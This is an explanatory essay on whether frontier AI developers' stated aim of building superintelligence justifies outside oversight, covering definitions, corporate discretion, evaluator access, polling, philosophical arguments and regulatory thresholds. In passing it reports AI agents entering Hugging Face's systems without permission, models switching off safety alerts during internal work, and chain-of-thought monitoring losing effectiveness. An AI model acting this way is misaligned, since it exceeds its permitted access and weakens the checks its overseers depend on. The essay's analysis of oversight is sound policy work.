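# Whether AI companies' stated goal of building superintelligence justifies external oversight

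## What frontier developers say they are building, and who can see inside them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the start-up Safe Superintelligence, have announced that they intend to build it. They make most of the decisions about its development themselves. One of the main disputes in AI policy is now whether their goal entitles outsiders, such as governments, independent testers and the public, to watch them, question them and in some cases stop them.

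The dispute intensified in Washington in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta each published a blueprint for handling very capable AI between July 14 and July 28. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also signed a petition asking the US government to prepare international means of slowing development, in case AI starts to advance faster than humans can control it.

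### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is well above that, but nobody has settled how far, and Fortune (2025) fairly called it a vague term. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has itself used two definitions of AGI. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which sounds closer to superintelligence. Google DeepMind's safety team put AGI at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, according to a comparison of company safety plans by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, described a more demanding usage in *Towards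 Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), writing that people often take AGI to match human performance at all tasks and superintelligence to go far beyond it. In a report on OpenAI's Charter, Euronews (2026) even spelled out AGI as "artificial general superintelligence".

A system that outperforms people at most paid work but cannot run an original research program would be AGI by the Charter's definition but not by the usage Suleyman described. A promise or statute that takes effect "at AGI" would therefore apply at different times depending on whose definition was used, and the company with the system would be well placed to argue that it did not apply yet.

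OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed capability thresholds based on perplexity, which the company calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but it depends on the test text and on how the model splits words into fragments, so companies would have to agree on both before they could compare results. It also measures only prediction, so two models with the same score may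 differ a good deal in what they can do with tools and a week of unsupervised work.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. External oversight is scrutiny of such a company by people it does not employ or control, including testers who can only publish findings and regulators who can order a halt. Transparency means that a developer discloses what it is building, what it has found and how it makes decisions. Accountability means that it must answer to someone who can impose consequences.

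A company can be very transparent and still have little accountability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes model cards and risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) treats this remark as proof that a long report is not necessarily a complete one. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei had named transparency legislation as "the right place to start". Such a law would limit what companies could omit, but whether the disclosures led to anything would depend on who had the power to act on them.

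### What the companies say they aim to build

Safe Superintelligence states its aim most plainly, promising on its website "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross and announced it on June 19, 2024, according to Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* (2024). The company plans to raise capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them. The founders say that having no other products protects them from short-term commercial pressure. But it also leaves outsiders with no product to test until the company reaches superintelligence.

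In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs. In an internal memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, he said he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter of July 30, 2025, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", citing early signs that Meta's systems were slowly improving themselves. He said Meta aimed "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone", meaning an assistant that knows its user deeply and perhaps sees and hears through the user's glasses. He said others in the industry instead want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work".

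Microsoft started late because its agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, measured by the number of calculations used in training (Fortune, 2025). After the terms changed, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team on November 6, 2025. He calls its goal "Humanist Superintelligence" and envisions systems that specialize in one domain and have restricted autonomy. His leading example is medicine, where a Microsoft system reached 85% on a set of very hard diagnostic cases on which, he wrote, human doctors reach about 20% at most. Such specialized systems would fall short of superintelligence as most people use the word, and Suleyman chose the narrower design partly because he thinks it is easier to contain. He also admitted that no developer or safety researcher he had met had a reassuring answer on how to keep control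 of unrestricted superintelligence, and wrote that "accountability and oversight are to be welcomed when the stakes are this high".

OpenAI's wording has changed the most. Its 2018 Charter was about AGI. In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence", which TechRadar later contrasted with the company's calmer language in 2026. The Decoder reported that, for OpenAI's tenth anniversary, he predicted the company would likely build superintelligence within ten years. Gioino (2026) noted in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company had dropped the word "safely" from its mission. Then, in *Our principles*, published on April 26, Altman (2026) set the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". TechRadar and Euronews both remarked on how little the document discussed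 AGI.

OpenAI kept the same goal when its tone changed. Six weeks afterwards, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Jakub Pachocki listed three goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced the company's policy proposals with the words "as we move toward superintelligence". In the November 30 statement, OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also asked for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, a question it said society must answer. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

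Anthropic prefers other terms to "superintelligence". Amodei writes of "powerful AI", and his long essay of January 2026 uses the image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twelve times, by Quartz's count. Quartz described this as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed, which meets any ordinary definition of superintelligence. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the commentator thezvi, treats the terms as equivalent, referring to Anthropic's commitment to "racing to superintelligence (here 'powerful AI')". Amodei also uses a related word in the January essay, where he worries about people with a "superintelligent genius in their pocket". Anthropic differs from other developers in its attitude to speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay by Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable"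 but argues for slowing down enough to keep it safe.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison from late 2025 is a useful guide to Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers, although it covers plans for handling risk more than ambitions. Google DeepMind's safety team plans around AGI, and its April 2025 research agenda concerns severe, civilization-scale harm from such systems. In one of the July blueprints, the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a federally supervised body to test models before release. Elon Musk's xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025 with numerical thresholds for a few critical risks, but the institute found no strategy from xAI for existential safety, meaning protection against human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Nor did it find a public policy on existential risk published by the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Alibaba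 Cloud. Z.ai told the institute that it was working on a strategy but had no explicit one yet. Chinese developers matter here whatever they announce, because Axios reported that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had reached frontier-level performance by the summer of 2026.

None of the eight companies in that comparison, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a quantitative safety plan, by which the institute means numerical bounds on the risk that control or alignment fails. (Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend.) Developers have published much more about risk since then, so the finding may be out of date. Still, by late 2025 several of them had announced the goal of building superintelligence without saying publicly how likely they thought they were to lose control while pursuing it.

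### What a developer decides alone

A developer makes at least six decisions about a model in which outsiders usually have no say: whether to start or stop training, whether to use the finished model internally, how much of its research to hand to that model, whether to release it, whether to delay its release, and whether to tell anyone when something goes wrong. Here, "corporate discretion" means the freedom to make these decisions. Laws in a few places have begun to attach duties to some of them.

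OpenAI's pause of September 2026 shows how the first decision works in practice. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it did safety and security work, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". It says it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The pause may well have been responsible, but OpenAI could start and end it without anyone outside the company agreeing. The old cap on Microsoft's training runs is an exception, since a contract with a business partner limited the size of its models.

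Developers use their models internally well before release, and this use can have significant effects. At the start of August, OpenAI said that an internal version of Astra, then its next major model family, had produced research advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. No customer had access to Astra at that point. Google DeepMind has recognized that internal use carries its own risks, and when it revised its safety framework in September 2025, it extended the safeguards to large-scale internal deployment.

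The most important internal use is AI research. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. A developer can therefore use a good model to help build the next one, which can speed up work on the one after that, while the product on sale stays the same. Each company's management decides internally how much of this work to automate and with what human checks. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), Anthropic has given itself until January 15, 2027 to write a policy framework on the speed of AI development, on the grounds that automated research could let capabilities grow faster than safety governance can follow.

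Public oversight therefore tends to come late. By the time a rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale applies to a model, the developer has already trained and tested it, and may have spent months using it to build a successor. Such a rule might not apply to Safe Superintelligence until its work is finished.

People notice when companies release or delay a model. Musk has said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies can keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Slower releases would reduce misuse by customers but would not change the internal loop. Companies can also be too cautious. Altman recalls that OpenAI once worried about releasing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of GPT-2, an early model, and he now calls that worry misplaced. Publishing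 weights is the one release decision that a developer cannot reverse, because anyone can copy the files, as they can with Kimi K3.

Developers are also under competitive pressure. Huxiu, a Chinese business outlet, relays a report by The Information that cites two people with knowledge of an internal OpenAI meeting. According to them, Altman said he favored an international inspection body for the most advanced AI, but told employees that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree. The account is second-hand and describes a conversation rather than a strategy, but it is consistent with what OpenAI has said publicly about the downsides of its September pause.

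The last of the six decisions is disclosure. The victim may report a model that misbehaves on somebody else's computers, but when an incident stays inside the company, usually only the company can reveal it. For example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had wrongly switched off safety alerts during internal repair work in October.

### Who can look inside in December 2026

Most outside access to frontier developers depends on the developer's consent. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models under agreements with the companies. Independent evaluators come by invitation, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the most access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff were starting to receive employee-like access. Six of them have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly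 comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and they may publish without prior approval apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio on the lowest, where publication needs Anthropic's permission. OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House accord on independent evaluation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomed the commitments but judged on December 3 that the laboratories were not delivering the full access they had promised, in part because they have intellectual property to hide. In some places, regulators have a legal right to some information.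 Under SB 53, a California law, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework separate from its own safety policy. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also preparing an industry standards body for late 2026 or early 2027, but still disagree on whether it should test models itself or leave that to third parties.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Campaigners asked for a pause in AI development as early as 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that proposed embedded evaluators, Amodei (2026) says the idea made little sense then because models could not act coherently as agents. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI now helps to build the next generation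 of AI. The second is that AI agents had entered outside systems without permission. He says OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and that similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei sells the technology he describes, so readers may reasonably discount his claim that it is astonishingly powerful. But OpenAI describes much the same direction. Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to become the determining factor in the pace of progress within a few years. Outsiders have few ways to measure how far that has gone, because the evidence consists of internal code, experiments and staff time.

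Developers may also become less able to see inside their own models. They have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. An outside evaluator who works alongside a developer's staff and reads the same text would lose the same evidence.

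## Whether a stated goal is a reason for oversight

Announcing a plan to build superintelligence does not hurt anyone. People who treat the announcement as a reason for oversight usually have a longer argument in mind, which goes roughly like this:

1. The developer is trying to build superintelligence.
2. The developer says that success could cause grave or irreversible harm.
3. The people who would suffer the harm have not agreed to the risk.
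4. Society has to prevent harm of this kind during development, because nobody could undo it afterwards.
5. So people outside the company have a claim to check what it is doing.

A right for outsiders to check a developer's work is weaker than a power to stop it. Such a right means that outsiders should see enough of the work to judge how dangerous it is, and that the developer owes them answers. The case for a power to halt development needs further premises about who should hold that power and how well they would use it.

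The fourth premise is the least familiar, because the law mostly deals with dangerous products after they hurt someone. The victim sues and wins damages, and the prospect of paying makes other manufacturers more careful. This works badly when the possible damages exceed everything the company owns, and it fails completely if the harm is so severe that no courts are left to award damages. It also depends on harm starting around the point of sale, but developers use their strongest models internally well before then.

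Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises describe a danger and the conclusion is about what a developer owes to other people. A solo mountaineer also runs a grave risk, but strangers have no right to inspect her ropes. The argument can be completed in at least three ways, which justify different amounts of oversight.

### Why the risk might give outsiders a claim

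A company's own words are the easiest ground to use in a political argument. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023, quoted industry leaders on the danger in her evidence to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". An executive who has said such things cannot easily tell a legislature that the danger is too speculative to check. Courts reason similarly about negligence, where a defendant who knew of a danger will find it harder to avoid liability than one who could not have known.

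If a company's statements are the justification for oversight, companies that say nothing are exempt. If two developers are building the same system and only one warns about it, it would be odd to subject only that one to oversight. A company's statements are good evidence that a risk exists and that the company knows about it, but a separate argument is needed to show why the risk matters to outsiders.

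Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who works on the ethics of risk, holds that everyone has a presumptive right that other people not put them at risk. Applied strictly, this right would rule out driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians without asking them. Hansson therefore allows the right to be overridden when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk. Pedestrians bear the risk from cars, for example, and in return they get ambulances, deliveries and the chance to drive, under rules that bind every driver.

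Frontier AI does not currently fit that description well. The benefits could be enormous, but the people at risk have no guarantee of a share. The risk is also mostly one-way, because very few people could impose a comparable risk on the staff of an AI company. Outside checks would help make the arrangement fair, much as vehicle inspections and driving tests help make traffic fair.

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, gives a reason for oversight that concerns power more than risk. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who may leave the slave alone for life but could interfere at any time. Pettit wants people to be able to contest the power others hold over them, and the holders of that power to be required to consider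 those people's interests. By this standard, a company that controlled a superintelligence would have far too much unchecked power over everyone else, even if its executives were decent.

Pettit counts a capacity as dominating only if it is more or less ready for use, which excludes one that somebody might develop later. By this definition, a company that is aiming at superintelligence but has not built it does not yet dominate anyone, at least not through superintelligence. One can reply that if a power would be impossible to contest once somebody had it, people must contest it earlier. That seems right, but it extends Pettit's theory and needs its own defense.

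Hansson's and Pettit's objections do not always apply to the same cases. Suppose a developer convinced everyone that its superintelligence would never malfunction and that nobody could misuse it by accident or theft. Most of Hansson's objection would disappear, but Pettit's would remain because one company would still decide whom the system served. Hansson's objection applies more strongly than Pettit's to a small laboratory running a reckless experiment with viruses, which puts millions at risk but has hardly any power over anybody. Someone who relies on Hansson will therefore want inspectors to look mainly at safety, while someone who relies on Pettit will also want them to look at who inside the company gives orders to the model and whether anyone can overrule those people.

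### What OpenAI has already granted

OpenAI has accepted much of the argument in its own publications. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive", which is very close to the fourth premise. They expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would cover any effort above a certain level of capability or resources, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

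OpenAI wrote that the governance of the most powerful systems, including decisions about their deployment, "must have strong public oversight". It also said that people around the world should democratically set the bounds within which AI systems operate, but admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this.

The same document contains two large qualifications. OpenAI wanted to exempt everything below a significant capability threshold from what it called burdensome mechanisms, such as licenses and audits, because it thought the risks of 2023 systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. It also argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might not work either. So a company could accept the 2023 document in full and still say it was too early for inspections.

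That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The exemption depended on a judgment about that year's models, and by September 2026 OpenAI was worried enough about its most capable models to pause training them. It would be hard to argue that their risks are still like those of ordinary internet products. But if a developer decides for itself when it has crossed the threshold, it could keep the exemption for as long as it likes.

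Altman and Brockman's statement of November 30, 2026 adds to these concessions. OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. It also acknowledged that perfect alignment might not be enough, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. It said that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". Altman's accompanying post, which NDTV Profit reproduced, said that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

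If society should set the limit, a developer that passes the limit society would have chosen, before society has had the chance to choose, has made the decision alone. Society also cannot enforce a limit, or know that the decision has become urgent, unless someone outside the company can tell how far the company has got. In this sense, OpenAI's position requires some outside checking.

OpenAI's statement requires less than some readers might think. OpenAI left society to decide where AI development should end up, but it had already committed to building smarter AI. It also described standards that developers would work out together, without saying which public body would represent society. Competing companies would act more responsibly by agreeing on a limit among themselves than by having none, but people who never took part could reasonably object that nobody had asked them.

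### Whether the public has agreed

Nobody has asked the world's population for permission to build superintelligence, and it is not obvious what asking would involve. Individual consent cannot be the standard, because it would give each person a veto. The realistic alternative is for people to agree collectively, through institutions they recognize as having the right to decide on their behalf. A public statement in October 2025 took this approach, calling on AI companies to halt work on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Fortune (2025) reported that one of the statement's supporters, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" in such decisions.

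Polls are a poor substitute for that kind of agreement, but they suggest that buy-in does not already exist in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents thought companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, while 9% were against. Given four options on pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and a further 47% wanted them to slow down. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

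The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults in almost the same week, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. A quarter thought the pace was about right. Around eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly summarized the network's own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

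These polls came soon after the summer's incidents with AI agents, so some of the alarm may fade. But support for outside checks predates the incidents. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% said independent experts should test and evaluate AI products. In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

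Answers to the more frightening questions depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Weeks later, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked people to rate various risks, and only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The results are compatible, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something she thinks is unlikely. But campaigners and industry lobbyists can give very different impressions of public opinion by quoting only the figure that suits them.

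Poll results also depend on which alternatives respondents are offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, in which people had to pick one of two policies. Required safeguards won all six pairings that included them. However, that option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the option without regulation placed all the responsibility on users. This wording likely favored safeguards, since few people would choose to be responsible for a bioweapon. The Quinnipiac question is better evidence because it mentions a drawback of oversight, although only one. Quinnipiac also found that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how respondents would rank that against safety.

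The ABC, Post and Ipsos results suggest that using a developer's products is not a kind of agreement, though a developer with hundreds of millions of users might say it is. Half of the respondents said AI was good for them personally, yet 57% said it was bad for society. Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing letters without accepting the risks of whatever the company builds next, and people who never use it face those risks too.

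So the third premise looks sound for the United States, where people have not agreed to development on its present terms. But most of the people at risk live elsewhere, and an American majority cannot consent for them. The polls also support only part of the argument. More of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%), so much of the demand for safety standards may have little to do with superintelligence. Majority support for a policy also doesn't show that it would work well.

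### Whether the goal is only marketing

Many people outside the industry doubt the first premise. A company that claims to be building the most powerful technology in history will find it easier to raise money and hire researchers, whether or not it knows how to build it. Even warnings that the technology might end the world can work as advertising, because they make it sound very powerful.

Toner told senators that people in policy often treat talk of AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", while the companies' scientists and engineers regard it as "an entirely serious goal". She said many of them thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She pointed to the billions of dollars and thousands of talented people that the companies had committed to the work. William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and appeared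 at the same hearing, likewise wrote that the companies were "raising billions of dollars towards this goal" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

Both witnesses knew the industry from the inside, and neither spoke for a company that stood to gain from the claim. Toner had left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman, so she was not a neutral observer, but a critic has little reason to make the company's ambitions sound more credible than they are. Her evidence is about AGI, which she described as AI roughly as smart as a human, so it supports the claim about superintelligence only indirectly. It also shows that people in the companies believe in the goal, but not that they will reach it.

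A firm's announcement that it aims to build superintelligence can be weak evidence that it will succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gives a firm a 10% chance of success. Suppose also that 90% of the firms that will succeed announce the goal, as do 70% of those that will fail, because it helps with fundraising. Out of 1,000 such firms, 90 of the 100 that will succeed and 630 of the 900 that will fail would announce it. Firms that will succeed would therefore make 90 of the 720 announcements, so hearing one would raise the observer's estimate from 10% to 12.5%.

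Now suppose that the firm also does something expensive, and that firms that will succeed are four times as likely to do it as firms that will not. The announcement left the odds at 1 to 7. Multiplying by four makes them 4 to 7, which is a probability of about 36%. The general rule, Bayes' theorem in its odds form, is that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true:

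new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the firm will succeed ÷ chance of the evidence if it will not)

Heavy spending on computing power and research staff is the obvious example of a company making a sacrifice. OpenAI's September pause may be another, because a company that talked about dangerous systems only as advertising would have little reason to let competitors gain on it. OpenAI also says it decided to publish its progress on perplexity even though the figures are competitively sensitive, which would be a smaller sacrifice.

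The fourfold figure is a guess and may be too high, because firms that fail also spend heavily, particularly when investors are enthusiastic. If the true ratio were two, the result would be 22%. The spending is also not fully independent of the announcement, since a firm may have to build a data center to convince investors that it means what it announced. The starting estimate matters even more. An observer who began at 1% would reach only about 5% after both pieces of evidence.

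The marketing objection is therefore mostly right about companies' announcements but much weaker against their conduct. It is also limited because a company that fails to reach superintelligence may still build something dangerous on the way, as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed. And a company that tells investors it is pursuing superintelligence, then tells a regulator that this is just talk, raises the question of whether it misled those investors. Securities law tolerates a good deal of vague optimism, so this might not lead to a lawsuit, but the position would be awkward to defend in public.

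### Aims, harms and what should trigger a duty

Another objection to oversight applies even if the companies mean what they say. Having an aim does not in itself harm anyone, and free societies do not normally supervise people because of what they hope to achieve. Many start-ups plan to end aging or replace every power station, and no one inspects them because of those stated goals.

In criminal law, a person who only wants to commit a robbery has committed no crime, but one who has taken a substantial step towards it may be guilty of an attempt. The analogy is limited, because building superintelligence is not a crime and oversight is not a punishment. But it suggests that an aim should count for more once somebody has the means to pursue it and has started to use them. A company with several billion dollars' worth of chips would then owe outsiders much more than a founder with the same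 stated goal and only a laptop, who would owe them very little.

Regulators also supervise many businesses that have no harmful aims, such as banks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), US policy scholars Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan use banks to explain why governments sometimes supervise a whole firm instead of approving its products one at a time. They argue that a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a dangerous one overnight, whereas a drug on the market cannot usually become riskier because of something its manufacturer does later. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because its risks depend on how a developer trains, guards, monitors and uses its systems from day to day.

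A more practical problem is that if the law imposed a duty on any company that says it is building superintelligence, companies would stop saying so. They could write "powerful AI" or "advanced assistants" instead and continue the same work. Outsiders would also lose information, because much of what they know about developers' plans comes from voluntary letters and interviews. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that rules that apply only once a model has shown dangerous properties would give developers "perverse incentives" to avoid investigating or disclosing those properties.

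The reason for a rule can be separate from the condition that activates it. Speed limits exist because fast cars kill people, but a police officer only needs to measure the speed. Likewise, legislators can treat the companies' ambitions as a reason to write a law and base its coverage on something they can observe. The main candidates are computing power, revenue and research spending.

Computing power is the most familiar of these. Training a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, and in 2023 OpenAI suggested tracking both. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited the period when developers made progress mainly by scaling up pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because regulators could see who was scaling up and roughly predict the results. SB 1047, a California bill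 that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as multiplications) used in training.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released the first version of o1, a model that improved largely by spending more time reasoning over each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They also list cases where it is unclear what to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or let a model keep learning after release. The total depends on how these cases are counted, so a company near the threshold could choose a method that keeps it below. Defining which models the law should cover is also difficult. Bullock and colleagues (2024),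 in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, note that industry and government mostly agree that the law should recognize a category of the most advanced systems, but the American and European definitions they discuss differ somewhat.

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easier to measure than a stated goal, but a revenue threshold would miss Safe Superintelligence, the company that states the goal most plainly. It has promised not to sell any products until it has built a superintelligence.

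Research spending would be a better criterion in that case. In their sample legislation, Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so the rule would not cover small companies. The definition of relevant research still refers to intentions, since it covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models that can match or surpass typical human thinking across a wide range of tasks. But a company could not avoid the rule by keeping quiet about its aim, because the word "foreseeable" would let a court infer that aim from the work itself.

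A company might split its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and that it would be conspicuous in such a small industry. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous capabilities spreading to cheaper models well behind the frontier. A related weakness, which they do not dwell on, is that the cost of reaching a given capability may fall if AI systems take over much of the research. A spending threshold could then miss a company at the frontier. Legislators could reduce this risk by applying the law to any company that crosses either a spending or a computing threshold, and by reviewing both thresholds regularly.

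None of these triggers determines how demanding the duties should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from disclosure requirements to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations undergo, and they take no position on where AI belongs in it.

### When oversight is worth its cost

Some of the disagreement about how much to demand comes down to a comparison of expected losses. Let *p* be the chance that a developer succeeds in building superintelligence, *q* the chance of serious harm if it does, and *L* the size of the loss. Without oversight, the expected loss is *p* × *q* × *L*. Suppose oversight averts a share *d* of that loss and costs *C*. It is then worth having if

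*p* × *q* × *d* × *L* > *C*

With *p*, *q* and *d* each at 0.1, the left side is a thousandth of *L*, so oversight is worthwhile if it costs less than that. For a loss of $100 trillion, roughly one year of world economic output, the limit would be $100 billion. These numbers are also illustrative, and the limit changes in proportion to each.

| Assumption | Oversight pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
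| *p*, *q* and *d* all 0.1 | 1/1,000 of the loss |
| *p* rises to 0.125 after the developer's announcement | 1/800 |
| *p* rises to about 0.36 after costly conduct as well | about 1/275 |
| *p* falls to 0.01 | 1/10,000 |
| *d* rises to 0.5, with *p* and *q* at 0.1 | 1/200 |

Amodei's old estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe is roughly an estimate of *p* × *q*, since he did not make it conditional on success. If we take the low end and leave *d* at 0.1, oversight would be worthwhile if it cost less than a hundredth of the loss. By the estimate of at least one developer's chief executive, then, the case for oversight is about ten times as strong as in the first row of the table.

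People who think superintelligence is distant or impossible dispute *p*. Those who expect alignment research to succeed, or who trust developers to be careful without supervision, dispute *q*. Supporters of private auditing tend to argue that skilled auditors with good access can achieve a high *d* with a modest *C*. Supporters of a ban often think *q* is very high and that auditing would avert little of the harm, so they want a measure with a much larger *d*, even if *C* is also much larger.

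Opponents of mandatory oversight concentrate on *C* and *d*. They think *C* consists mainly of slower medical and economic progress and lost ground to China, rather than auditors' salaries. They may also think that *d* is negative, because rules that slow a careful developer could let a careless one take the lead, or because a weak inspection could reassure people who ought to stay worried. If *d* is negative, oversight makes matters worse even if *C* is zero.

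The argument about *p* may matter less than it seems. Suppose the main drawback of oversight is that it delays the benefits of superintelligence. Those benefits arrive only if the developer succeeds, so the expected loss from delay, like the expected harm averted, is proportional to *p*, and *p* cancels out. The question is then whether the harm that oversight would avert outweighs the benefits it would postpone, assuming the developer succeeds. A skeptic who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely can still object to the direct burdens of oversight, but has little basis for objecting to the lost benefits.

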